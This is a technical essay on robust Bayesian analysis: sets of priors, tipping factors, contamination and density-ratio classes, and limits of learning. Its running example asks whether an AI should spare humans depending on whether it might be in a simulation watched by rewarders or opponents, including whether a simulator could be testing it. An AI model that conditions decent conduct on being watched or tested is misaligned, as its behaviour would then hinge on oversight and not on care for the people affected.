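The answer changes when the lower limit falls below about 10⁻²⁰. An AI would refrain whether it expected a rewarder with a ratio of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰, so the difference hardly matters as a belief about the world. It affects the answer only because a longer range leaves less probability for large values of u. The shape of the distribution is just as arbitrary as the lower limit. Spreading the probability evenly over u itself, between 10⁻⁶ and 10², raises the average P(R) to about 0.95.

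If we add opponents with the same distribution as rewarders, the limits no longer matter. The averages of P(R) and P(O) are then equal, and refraining is the better choice because acting has a downside in the ordinary world. But this result assumes that rewarders and opponents are exactly balanced, and a lack of reasons to favor either doesn't establish that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that averaging a set of priors by a second-order probability produces a single ordinary prior. If that prior determines the choice, the set is redundant. Williamson raises the opposite worry that anyone who finds one probability too precise should also find the boundaries of a set too precise, and that the same objection recurs at each higher level. He calls this the "uncertainty escalator". The encyclopedia answers that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.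 For a sensitivity analysis, that means averaging priors when there is a reason for the weights. When there is no such reason, Γ should include the priors with different limits and shapes, as well as their averages.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If Γ contains every possible prior, the expected value of acting in the standard example runs from −10, when an opponent is certain, to +10, when a rewarder is certain. This set is sure to include the correct prior, but it is too wide to settle whether to act. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, reports that the set of all priors usually produces posterior probabilities from 0 to 1 and is useful in few cases. In one of those cases, Berger and Sellke used it in 1987 to prove that p-values cannot count as evidence for or against the hypothesis that a quantity has one exact value.

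One reason to choose the widest set of priors is its apparent neutrality. Bradley cites a theorem that partly supports this reason, showing that the widest set is the only coherent one that stays the same under every relabeling of the possibilities. But it also includes priors under which observing heads makes tails nearly certain, and he concludes that so much neutrality makes learning impossible. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is more general.

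At the other extreme, an analyst can choose a set of priors that guarantees the answer. Suppose u may vary from 0.2 to 0.4 and v from 0.01 to 0.09. The smallest possible difference is 0.11, so acting is better under every prior in the set. This apparent robustness follows directly from the limits, and raising the upper limit on v to 0.15 would remove it. An analyst can easily make this mistake unintentionally. Pericchi warns that sets with only a few adjustable parameters may be too narrow because they omit priors with a different shape.

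Pericchi also distinguishes a class of reasonable priors from a reasonable class of priors. In the first, each prior must be one that a sensible person could hold. In the second, individual priors may be odd, but the highest and lowest answers they produce must describe the person's uncertainty well. The first approach is better for arguments about simulators because a critic can ask who could believe any prior in the set and why, and what is wrong with any prior that was excluded.

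The second question is the more useful check against allowing too narrow a range of priors. In the example above, the analyst should find the nearest excluded prior that favors refraining, such as u = 0.2 with v = 0.11, and justify excluding it. Changing the answer is not a valid reason to exclude a prior, and analysts can more easily avoid excluding one for that reason if they set the limits before calculating anything.

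### May a rational agent hold a set of priors?

So far Γ has been a list of priors that an analyst cannot exclude. Some philosophers go further and hold that one rational person's beliefs may themselves be a set of probability functions. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against this view, but first gives an example that makes it appealing. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetries for estimating the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and 54 percent seems no better an answer than 18 or 91.

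The philosopher James Joyce thinks that evidence like this calls for a spread of probabilities, even from someone with no limits on computation. The statistician Peter Walley agrees that probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information. Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get a 0.5 probability of heads, but only the first number has much evidence behind it. A set of probabilities can show this difference if it contains only 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

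Defenders of precise probabilities reply that a single prior also shows how much evidence supports a probability. One more head barely changes the probability for a coin that has been tossed many times, but changes it a lot for a coin that has rarely been tossed. This reply works for coins but fails for hypotheses that predict the same data. No evidence will ever change the ratio of their probabilities, so an arbitrary ratio will be exactly as stable as a well-founded one.

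Elga's objection concerns action. He imagines two bets, offered one right after the other to someone who cares only about money and knows both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so nobody should refuse both. Someone with a precise probability of rain would never refuse both, since A is attractive below 60 percent and B above 40 percent. But if the person has a set of priors ranging from 10 to 80 percent, each bet looks good under some priors and bad under others. Many rules for choosing with a set of priors would then permit refusing A and then B.

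A rule could require people to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. Elga answers that evidence too vague to fix a probability of 45 percent is also too vague to make $45 the exact value of a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Another rule could require anyone who has refused A to accept B. Elga replies that the money at stake in B is the same whether or not A was offered first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

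Elga's list of failed rules included some that do forbid refusing both bets, as Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out. Elga, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this for the rule that maximizes the lowest expected value over the set. Someone with a maximally wide range who follows this rule can foresee that if they accept A, they will also accept B and gain a certain $5, and that if they refuse A, they will refuse B and get nothing. They therefore accept A. However, the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend the more permissive rules, and object that Elga's reasoning would equally show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

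Roger White's objection is about learning. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. White takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then paints over the marks that show which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with X facing up. Before you looked, your probability of heads was 1/2. Now you know that the coin landed heads exactly if X is true, so your probability of heads also ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if not-X had landed facing up. White finds it absurd that a seemingly irrelevant observation should replace a definite 1/2 with that whole range, especially when you could predict the change before looking.

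The reply is that the observation is irrelevant only to someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone confident of X should think the coin landed heads, and someone confident that X is false should think it landed tails. People with different precise opinions about X would all start by giving heads a probability of 1/2 and then disagree after the observation, without any of them making a mistake. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities would not avoid them all.

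It is also hard to tell a good set of priors from a bad one. For precise probabilities, some scoring rules give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no rule does this for sets of probabilities. So even with a record of outcomes, this kind of score could not reward people for choosing a set of the right width.

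The analyst can choose Γ without settling this dispute. Elga requires each rational person to have precise probabilities, but he leaves open whether the same evidence permits different people to have different ones. If it does, Γ can be the set of precise priors that the evidence permits, and a conclusion is robust if everyone with one of those priors would reach it. The dispute matters more when the priors in Γ lead to different conclusions and one person has to act.

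### Scenarios nobody has thought of

The priors in every set described so far assign probabilities to scenarios that someone has listed. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers what happens when nobody has thought of many of the relevant futures. He argues that people who want to do the most good overall, counting everyone affected, cannot trust their intuitions about which strategy is better to account precisely enough for possibilities they have never considered. He therefore replaces the single expected value of a strategy with a range that allows for those possibilities, and argues that the ranges are too wide to compare. *Cluelessness* sets out the argument in numbered premises, one of which is that people should not always force themselves to settle on a best guess. It concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer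 any act to any other.

Critics attack different premises. A forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses the conclusion because the argument needs imprecise probabilities. *A case for ignoring unawareness* points out that choosing a prior and a utility scale also introduces imprecision. These choices may be a worse problem than unawareness, since there may be no correct prior or scale to be ignorant of.

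In a small decision table, the analyst can work out how probable unlisted scenarios would have to be to change the decision. In the standard example, the analyst adds a column for all the scenarios nobody has thought of and lets w be its probability divided by that of the ordinary world. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, acting has a margin of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. If acting could gain or lose up to 10 in the new column, the column can reduce that margin by at most 10w. Acting therefore remains the better choice as long as w is below 0.1, which corresponds to about one fifteenth of the total probability. If the unlisted stakes could reach 1,000, w would have to be below 0.001.

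Having no reason to expect more unknown gains than losses, or the reverse, justifies only a set of priors that stays the same when gains and losses are swapped. Such a set still contains priors under which acting does badly, so we can't assume that the unknown gains and losses cancel. A low value of w therefore has to rest on how thoroughly people have searched for scenarios. *Alignment by default* left out several scenarios that a single commenter quickly came up with, which is some reason to doubt that w was small.

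## Computing the range and the tipping point

Once the analyst has chosen Γ, finding the range is a calculation, and the method depends on how the analyst describes the set. The simplest description gives an interval for each prior ratio. In the standard example, suppose the analyst says only that u lies between 0.01 and 10 and v between 0.001 and 1. The expected gain from acting is the average of the three payoffs, with weights 1, u and v:

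$$G(u,v)=\frac{-1+10u-10v}{1+u+v}$$

Raising u always increases this average because it moves the average toward 10, the highest payoff in the table, and raising v always lowers it by moving it toward −10. The gain is therefore lowest at u = 0.01 and v = 1, where it is −10.9/2.01, or about −5.4, and highest at u = 10 and v = 0.001, where it is 98.99/11.001, or about 9.0. Since the gain can be negative or positive, neither act is robust over this set.

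Separate intervals suit an analyst who can compare each scenario with the ordinary world to within a few orders of magnitude but doesn't know how the scenarios are related to each other. They leave out any relationship that does exist. For the two experts who put (u, v) at (0.3, 0.1) and (3, 1.5), using separate intervals lowers the bottom of the range from about 0.7 to about −4.6.

### Searching the corners

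With three scenarios, each prior is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in B, R and O. A limit such as u ≤ 10 means P(R) ≤ 10P(B), which cuts the triangle along a straight line, so a finite number of such limits leaves a polygon. Expected gain is linear in the probabilities, so priors with the same gain lie on a straight line, and the lines for different gains are parallel. As such a line moves across the polygon toward lower gains, it last touches the polygon at a corner or along an edge, which has a corner at each end.

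With more scenarios, the polygon becomes a many-sided solid. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (2016) gives the general result that such a set consists of all the weighted averages of a finite number of extreme points. The set must include its boundary. If u must be strictly less than 10, for example, the gain can get arbitrarily close to its upper bound but never reach it. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) excludes such open sets when it shows that the highest and lowest probabilities always occur at extreme points.

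Checking every combination of endpoints soon becomes impractical, since twenty ratios with an interval each have 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017), which deals with averages from samples with missing responses, shows that a much shorter search is enough. The analyst sorts the scenarios from worst payoff to best. In the prior with the lowest average payoff, every scenario below some cutoff has its highest allowed weight and every scenario above it has its lowest, because raising a scenario's weight pulls the average toward its payoff. The analyst tries each cutoff, so there are about as many candidate priors as scenarios.

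When the limits apply to the probabilities themselves, one can build the worst prior directly. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) has an example with four states, each with a probability between 1/5 and 1/3. Giving every state its minimum leaves 1/5 to distribute. Raising the worst state to 1/3 uses 2/15 of this, and the remaining 1/15 raises the second worst to 4/15.

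These shortcuts fail when a limit compares scenarios, as in v ≤ u/2, but linear programming still works. The gain is a ratio of two linear expressions, which a standard solver cannot handle directly. Dividing every weight by the total makes the gain linear, and the limits stay linear if we add one over the total as an extra unknown. *When Treatments Spill Over* (2026) uses the same step to bound estimated treatment effects when the weights behind them may be wrong by a given factor.

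An analyst who only wants to know whether acting is robust can skip the division. The total weight is always positive, so the gain has the same sign as −1 + 10u − 10v. Lavine computes bounds by repeating a test of this kind. His algorithm picks a trial value, checks whether any prior in the set gives an answer at least that high, and halves the interval that contains the bound. To check robustness, the analyst only needs to test a trial value of zero.

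### Contaminating a base prior

Some analysts mostly believe one prior and want to know how wrong it could be. Suppose this base prior assigns probabilities of 0.5 to B, 0.3 to R and 0.2 to O. The expected gain from acting is then −0.5 + 3 − 2 = 0.5.

The ε-contamination class mixes the base prior π₀ with another prior q, which gets a weight of ε:

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon q$$

If q can be any prior at all, the worst choice puts all its probability on the scenario with the lowest payoff and the best choice puts it all on the highest. With G₀ for the gain under the base prior, the bounds are

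$$(1-\varepsilon)G_0+\varepsilon d_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\varepsilon)G_0+\varepsilon d_{\max}$$

In the standard example, the lower bound is 0.5(1 − ε) − 10ε, or 0.5 − 10.5ε. It turns negative when ε exceeds 0.5/10.5, which is about 0.048. So the recommendation reverses if there is even a 5 percent chance that the base prior should be replaced by certainty in an opponent.

This class suits an analyst who worries that the base prior has missed something, because q can give probability to a scenario that π₀ rules out. If one of the missed scenarios could bring a loss of 1,000, acting stops being robust at an ε of about 0.0005. The same freedom makes the class a very severe test when the stakes are enormous. An ε of 0.001 lets the probability of an opponent rise from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻³, and few analysts who had arrived at 10⁻²⁰ would accept that as a small correction.

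Berger and Berliner also studied narrower classes, in which the contamination or the resulting prior must have a single peak. Simulators and predictors have no natural order, so that condition doesn't apply to them, but a comparison between hypotheses can also narrow the class. If every q must make a rewarder at least as probable as an opponent, the worst q puts all its probability on the ordinary world. The lower bound becomes 0.5 − 1.5ε, and acting remains better until ε reaches one third. Most of the danger in the unrestricted class therefore came from contaminations that favored the opponent over the rewarder.

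### Density ratios and the tipping factor

An analyst may instead suspect that every weight in the base prior is off by some factor. *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRobertis and Hartigan, 1981) introduced a class of priors for this case, now usually called the density-ratio class. Each scenario gets a lower limit l and an upper limit h for its weight. The weights can take any values between these limits, and the analyst then divides them by their total so that they add up to 1. A simple version sets l to the base probability p and h to kp, so the ratio of any two probabilities can differ from its base value by at most a factor of k.

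For any event E, the lowest probability over the class comes from giving E its lower weights and everything else its upper weights. The highest comes from doing the opposite:

$$\underline{P}(E)=\frac{l(E)}{l(E)+h(E^c)},\qquad \overline{P}(E)=\frac{h(E)}{h(E)+l(E^c)}$$

In the simple version, this multiplies or divides the odds of E by k. With k = 2, the probability of a rewarder ranges from 0.3/1.7 ≈ 0.18 to 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46.

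To find out when acting stops being better, the analyst needs only the sign of the gain. The worst weights multiply every losing scenario by k and leave every winning scenario alone. Under the base prior, R contributes a gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while B and O contribute losses of 0.5 and 2, or 2.5 together. Acting is better as long as 3 is greater than 2.5k, so it stops being better at k = 1.2. In general, if d is the difference in payoff between the recommended act and its alternative, the tipping factor is

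$$k^*=\frac{\sum_{d_i>0}p_i d_i}{\sum_{d_i<0}p_i|d_i|}$$

At k = 1.2, the worst prior assigns about 0.53 to B, 0.26 to R and 0.21 to O. It is so close to the base prior that hardly anyone could have grounds to accept one and reject the other.

The formula moves all the weights at once. Changing one ratio at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, someone who varies only v finds that it has to double before refraining is better. But the gains are 3 and the losses are 2, so the tipping factor is 1.5, and lowering u to 0.2 is enough.

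Opposed scenarios greatly affect the tipping factor. In the sunlight argument with u at 0.02, the tipping factor is about 44 million without opposed scenarios, but only 2 if they have a ratio of 0.01.

The table gives the whole range for the standard example as k grows.

| Factor k | Lowest gain | Highest gain | Prior with the lowest gain (B, R, O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
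| 1.2 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.21 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 2.69 | 0.42, 0.25, 0.33 |
| 10 | −6.25 | 7.43 | 0.18, 0.11, 0.71 |
| 1,000 | −9.95 | 9.97 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.996 |

The worst prior gives the ordinary world its upper weight at k = 1.2 but its lower weight at k = 2. This is because the ordinary world's payoff of −1 lowers an average near zero but raises an average of −1.25.

Published analyses differ in whether the factor limits the error in each weight or the change in the ratio of two weights. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) lets each weight be too high or too low by a factor of Λ, so the ratio of two weights can change by Λ². Under that convention, acting in the standard example stops being better at √1.2, or about 1.1. The difference is harmless here, but an error of "a factor of a thousand" could mean a factor of a million in the ratio,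 so the analyst should say which quantity the factor limits. The paper recommends its convention to researchers who can reason about the largest error for any single subject. For scenarios, this means researchers who can say that no weight is off by more than, for example, a factor of ten.

The density-ratio class is useful when nobody agrees on how finely to divide the scenarios, because merging hypotheses produces another density-ratio class, whose limits are the sums of the old ones (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025, *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*). An analyst who splits the opponent into ten kinds with the same payoff, keeps their total base probability at 0.2 and allows each kind an error of a factor of k will get the same range as before. Updating on evidence also produces another density-ratio class, and Wasserman proved in 1992 that no other class has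 both properties.

The limits can be hard to choose, as Pericchi warns. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure in which the analyst asks an expert for intervals of plausible probabilities, chooses shapes for the two limits and then looks for the smallest class consistent with the answers. Without an expert, they consider it reasonable to start from a precise prior and allow plausible deviations from it. The simple version with a single k does this, but no value of k can give a positive probability to a scenario to which the base prior gave zero.

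### Priors on groups of hypotheses

Sometimes the analyst can assign probabilities to groups of scenarios but not to the scenarios within them. For example, the analyst might give the ordinary world 0.5 and watchers of all kinds 0.5, but have no view about which kind of watcher is more common. Kudō in 1967 and Manski in 1981 studied sets of priors like this, which fix the probability of each group but not how it is divided within the group.

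For the lowest gain, each group puts all its probability on its worst member. For the highest, it puts all of it on the best:

$$\sum_g P(g)\min_{i\in g}d_i\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_g P(g)\max_{i\in g}d_i$$

In the standard example, the range is −0.5 ± 5, or from −5.5 to 4.5. Acting is better when rewarders make up more than 55 percent of the watchers. If the total probability of watchers is below 1/11, refraining is better for every prior in this class, even if every watcher is a rewarder.

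This class suits hypotheses that predict the same data. When such hypotheses are grouped together, data cannot change how probability is split within each group, so that split is the unrevisable part of the prior. Giacomini and colleagues use a set of priors for that part only. They also prove a version of the upper bound for expected losses, which takes the worst loss within each group and averages these losses over the groups.

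Letting the split within a group vary freely often allows priors that the analyst finds implausible. Pericchi says that a related class, which puts intervals on the probabilities of groups, is natural to elicit but includes very wild priors. The analyst can combine the approaches by giving the group a base split and contaminating only that split. If 60 percent of watchers are rewarders under the base prior, acting remains better until the contamination of the split exceeds 1/12, or about 8 percent.

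A related class of priors fixes the probability of each of several factors but not how the factors depend on each other. Lavine and others studied such priors in 1991, using ε-contamination to mix them with a base prior. This class suits a story whose steps have agreed probabilities but an unknown correlation, such as one that requires a civilization to be able to run simulations and to want to reward merciful AIs.

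### Kullback-Leibler neighborhoods

The last of the main classes contains every prior within a certain distance of the base prior, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_i \pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}}\le C$$

The divergence is zero when the two priors agree. It can be read as the average penalty, in a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, for using π₀ when π is correct. The boundary of this set is curved, so its extremes are not at corners. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, show that the worst prior nevertheless has a simple form. In terms of gains, it is

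$$\pi^*_i\propto\pi_{0,i}\,e^{-\lambda d_i}$$

Each scenario's weight falls or rises exponentially with its payoff, at a rate λ that grows with the radius C. To compute the range, the analyst increases λ from zero until the divergence reaches C.

In the standard example, the gain falls to zero at a λ of about 0.010, where the prior is about 0.506 for B, 0.272 for R and 0.222 for O. The divergence there is about 0.0025, roughly the same as between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 53.5 percent of the time. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) computes a quantity of this kind, the smallest divergence at which a model can reach a chosen target value. It serves the same purpose here as the tipping factor.

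C is hard to choose because few people have intuitions about its size. Watson and Holmes suggest examining the weights in the worst prior. If one or two very bad outcomes have almost all the probability, C is probably too large. They also suggest plotting each act's range against C to see where the ranges begin to cross.

This class works best when the base prior is a serious model whose errors are likely to be spread over many scenarios. Economists and control engineers have used it that way. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a version from control theory in which an imaginary adversary can distort the random disturbances by any amount but incurs a penalty equal to the divergence.

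Measuring changes to the prior by divergence is less suitable for scenarios with tiny probabilities and huge payoffs. Raising a scenario's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³ produces a divergence of only about 0.04, although the scenario's weight grows by a factor of 10¹⁷. Watson and Holmes assume that losses are bounded and say that an analyst can always cap them, for example at the GDP of the United States. An argument about an AI that might gain or lose a universe has no comparable cap.

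### Why local sensitivity can mislead

All these bounds are global. A local analysis uses only rates of change at the base prior and usually takes less computation. *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations* (Gustafson, 1996) derives such rates and uses them to approximate the range for small changes to the prior.

For the standard example and the density-ratio class, his approximation to the lower bound is 0.5 − 2.85 ln k. This gives a tipping factor of about 1.19, close to the exact 1.2. At k = 10 it gives −6.1, near the correct −6.25, but at k = 1,000 it gives about −19, which is impossible because no payoff in the table is below −10. The local method works well when a small change in the prior would tip the conclusion, but it is least reliable for the wide sets of priors that speculative arguments require.

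The rate also depends on how the analyst measures a change in the prior. Under ε-contamination, the lower bound initially falls at a rate of 10.5 per unit of ε, compared with 2.85 per unit of ln k for density ratios. Gustafson found larger gaps in his examples with normally distributed data, where the contamination measure was generally about a hundred times the density-ratio measure. The analyst can't tell from either rate alone whether the act changes.

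When a probability is small, testing a slight change in it can understate how much a large change would matter. Suppose u is known to be 0.2 and the analyst's best guess for v is 0.001, so the expected gain is about 0.82. Raising v by 10 percent lowers the gain by only about 0.0009, which makes the opponent seem irrelevant. If the analyst extends that rate, measured per unit of ln v, to a thousandfold increase, the predicted gain is 0.76, but the true gain at v = 1 is −4.1.

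Measuring v on an ordinary scale instead leads to the opposite error. The gain initially falls by about 9 per unit of v, so a straight line predicts a loss of 8.2 at v = 1, about twice the true loss. The exact calculation is no harder than either approximation, and it shows that acting is better until v reaches 0.1.

Watson and Holmes connect the two approaches by showing that, for Kullback-Leibler neighborhoods, the initial rate of change with λ equals the variance of the losses. In one of their invented examples, the choice is between funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients as they fall ill. Continuing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more and its bad outcomes are worse. The variance is a useful early warning that a small error in the model could reverse such a narrow preference. Finding how large an error it would take to reverse the preference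 still requires the global calculation.

### What to report

A reader needs the set of priors, the reasons for its limits, the range, the tipping factor, and the prior that produces the worst case. For the standard example with density ratios, a short report could read: "The base prior is 0.5 for B, 0.3 for R and 0.2 for O. If relative weights may be wrong by up to a factor of 10, the gain from acting runs from −6.25 to 7.43. The tipping factor is 1.2. The gain is lowest when the probabilities are 0.18 for B, 0.11 for R and 0.71 for O."

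The range should describe the difference between two acts, because separate ranges for each act can hide that one is better under every prior. For example, a third option in the standard example could be to act and also pay a pointless fee of 1. With the intervals for u and v used at the start, acting yields between −5.4 and 9.0, and acting with the fee yields between −6.4 and 8.0. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet paying the fee is worse under every prior. Watson and Holmes make the same point about plotting the worst expected loss of each act separately.

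The tipping factor lets readers apply their own doubts without accepting the analyst's set of priors. Someone who thinks the base prior could be wrong by a factor of 100 will trust a conclusion with a tipping factor of a million and reject one with a factor of 1.2. Lavine recommends something similar when limits are hard to set in advance: showing how the range grows as the limits widen. In his example of a yes-or-no trial with no data and a uniform prior on the chance of success, the probability of success is 0.5. Its upper bound rises to about 0.67 if the prior density may be halved or doubled, and to about 0.91 if it may change by a factor of ten either way.

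Stating the worst prior lets critics dispute a specific assumption. Gustafson notes an old complaint that the extremes in a global analysis may come from priors nobody would hold. With the intervals for u and v, the lowest gain, −5.4, required an opponent to be as probable as the ordinary world and a hundred times as probable as a rewarder. An analyst who finds that absurd should explain why and restrict the set of priors accordingly.

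Suppose the analyst can defend the claim that a rewarder is at least twice as probable as an opponent. Adding v ≤ u/2 to the intervals raises the lowest gain from −5.4 to about −0.94, while the highest remains 9.0. The worst prior now has u = 0.01 and v = 0.005, so both kinds of watcher are improbable and acting usually loses 1 unit with nothing in return. The remaining dispute is whether u could be below 0.2, the value acting requires under this constraint.

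## When evidence can narrow the range and when it cannot

Bayes' rule limits how much new evidence can help when a range includes opposite answers. If the evidence has a definite probability under each of R and B, it multiplies u by the same Bayes factor K for every prior in Γ. A range from a to b becomes one from Ka to Kb. The upper end is still b/a times the lower end, so on a log scale the range moves but keeps its width.

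Suppose there are no opponents and u lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10². In the standard example, acting is then better when u exceeds 0.1.

| Bayes factor K | Range of u | Range of P(R) | Robust act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 | 0.0000000001 to 0.0099 | Refrain |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.99 | None |
| 10³ | 0.001 to 10⁵ | 0.001 to 0.99999 | None |
| 10⁶ | 1 to 10⁸ | 0.5 to 0.99999999 | Act |

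Acting becomes robust only when K exceeds 10⁵, because the lowest ratio must rise above 0.1. Seventeen heads in a row provide about that much evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. Refraining becomes robust when K falls below 10⁻³.

Probabilities behave differently from ratios because they bunch up near 0 and 1. If u lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², nobody starts out giving a rewarder more than a 1 percent chance. Evidence with a K of 10⁴ would increase the disagreement, with probabilities running from 1 to 99 percent. With a K of 10⁸, every prior in the set would give a rewarder a probability of at least 99 percent. People with different priors come to agree in ordinary science because the evidence moves all their probabilities toward the same end of the scale, even though it never brings their ratios closer together and can increase their disagreement along the way.

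Evidence can also change the size of a whole class of priors while each ratio keeps its width. Wang and colleagues measure the size of a density-ratio class by dividing the total of the upper limits by the total of the lower limits. Suppose the ordinary world has a weight of 1 and a rewarder has a weight between 0.01 and 10. The size is then 11/1.01, or about 11. Evidence that favors the ordinary world by a factor of 100 reduces it to 1.1. Evidence that favors the rewarder by the same factor raises it to about 500, because most of the weight may then be on the rewarder, whose limits are far apart.

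Evidence that someone is watching usually multiplies u and v by the same K, so acting is better when K(u − v) exceeds 0.1. With u = 0.03 and v = 0.01, a K of 10 is enough. If the two values are swapped, the same evidence makes acting worse. When Γ contains both pairs with u > v and pairs with u < v, no amount of this evidence will make acting robust, so the analyst needs evidence that distinguishes rewarders from opponents.

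The Bayes factor K is the same for every prior only if each scenario gives the evidence a definite probability, and "simulation" may be too broad for that. Suppose a search for flaws in physics would find nothing in the ordinary world or in a perfect simulation, but would find nothing in only 1 percent of careless simulations. If the search finds nothing, K for a simulation is 0.01 when all simulations are careless and 1 when all are perfect. If Γ allows every mixture of the two, the search lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of 100 and leaves the top where it was. Listing careless and perfect simulations as separate scenarios gives each a definite K, and shows that the result is no evidence against perfect simulations.

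### Scenarios that predict the same observations

A perfect simulation and the world it copies are observationally equivalent, so K is 1 for anything the AI could observe. When scenarios are grouped so that each group contains only equivalent ones, the posterior of a scenario has two factors:

$$P(\text{scenario}\mid\text{data})=P(\text{group}\mid\text{data})\times P(\text{scenario}\mid\text{group})$$

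Data can change only the first factor. The second is the unrevisable prior, and Giacomini and colleagues draw several consequences from it.

Evidence can change a probability a great deal even when it cannot revise part of it. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 0.1 to a history in which humans later run perfect simulations of it, and a probability of 0.9 to being one of those simulations if that history is real, so its probability of being simulated is 0.09. The AI then sees humans raise money and pass laws to support such simulations, which is nine times as likely in that history as in the alternative. The probability of the history rises to 0.5, and the probability of being simulated rises to 0.45. The AI has learned about humans' plans but not about whether it is the original, so the 0.9 still comes from its prior and will not change.

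Comparing the prior with the posterior doesn't show whether data can settle a question. Giacomini and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the posterior is to the prior. If the set of priors Γ lets the chance of being a copy vary from 0.001 to 0.9, the probability that the AI is being simulated runs from 0.0005 to 0.45. More evidence that humans would run the simulations would widen this range, which would reach 0.001 to 0.9 if that became certain.

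Economists meet the same limit when they estimate how a change in monetary policy affects output. Data show how the economic variables move together, but many combinations of causes would produce the same movements. As data accumulate, the range of estimates shrinks to the values that fit those movements and then stops shrinking. An analysis with a single prior gives an interval inside that range, and only the prior determines where in the range it falls. To narrow the range further, economists add assumptions, for example about the direction of an effect. Data can refute such an assumption if no combination of causes both satisfies it and fits the movements. A comparison such as v ≤ u/2 can narrow the range in the same way in an argument about simulators, but if both kinds of simulator run perfect copies, the AI will see nothing that could refute it.

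The AI may be able to tell two scenarios apart only after it acts. A reward for sparing humans would be strong evidence of a rewarder, but it would come too late to inform the choice. The AI could try a small, reversible kindness first, but a simulator that wanted an honest test would have reason not to respond until the AI made the real choice.

### Near-ignorance about a hidden variable

An analyst who does not want to set any limits might let u range from 0 to infinity. Multiplying that range by any positive K leaves it unchanged, so P(R) still runs from 0 to 1 after any amount of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that such a range never properly describes anyone's beliefs, while Walley thinks that people who claim complete ignorance should expect belief inertia.

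Walley proposed using near-ignorant sets of priors, which allow every probability from 0 to 1 for the next outcome but restrict some other quantities. Those restrictions can make learning possible. Suppose 30 of the first 100 patients have a disease. With one common choice of set, the probability that the next patient has it now lies between 30/102 and 32/102, or about 0.29 and 0.31.

That calculation assumes that doctors can observe illness directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) considers a hidden variable that can be observed only indirectly, such as through a medical test with known error rates. Its theorem applies when the results have a positive probability whatever the true proportion of ill people is, and this probability varies continuously with the proportion. Any quantity that could take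 its whole range of values under the near-ignorant set then keeps that whole range, however many results come in. If the test has even a one-in-a-billion chance of error in each direction, the probability that the next patient is ill still runs from 0 to 1.

Extreme priors cause this. Suppose a test is wrong 1 percent of the time and 100 patients all test negative. The probability of these results is about 0.37 if nobody is ill and 10⁻²⁰⁰ if everybody is, so the Bayes factor against universal illness is almost 4 × 10¹⁹⁹. But a near-ignorant set has no limit on how strongly its priors can favor near-universal illness, so some favor it by more than this factor. A perfect test avoids the problem because a single negative result would be impossible if everybody were ill. Piatti and colleagues prove that, for the set in the example, the upper limit for a category falls below 1 only after an observation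 that the category could not have produced.

Whether the world is simulated is also a hidden variable, and almost any observation is possible either way. For example, an apparent flaw in physics could come from a faulty instrument rather than a simulation.

The theorem does not rule out learning with sets of priors. In preliminary experiments, Piatti and colleagues found that learning became possible once they excluded priors too close to certainty, however small the excluded zone. They think the main difficulty is justifying any particular zone. They also do not explain why near-ignorant sets have given useful results in practice, where people usually ignore observation errors.

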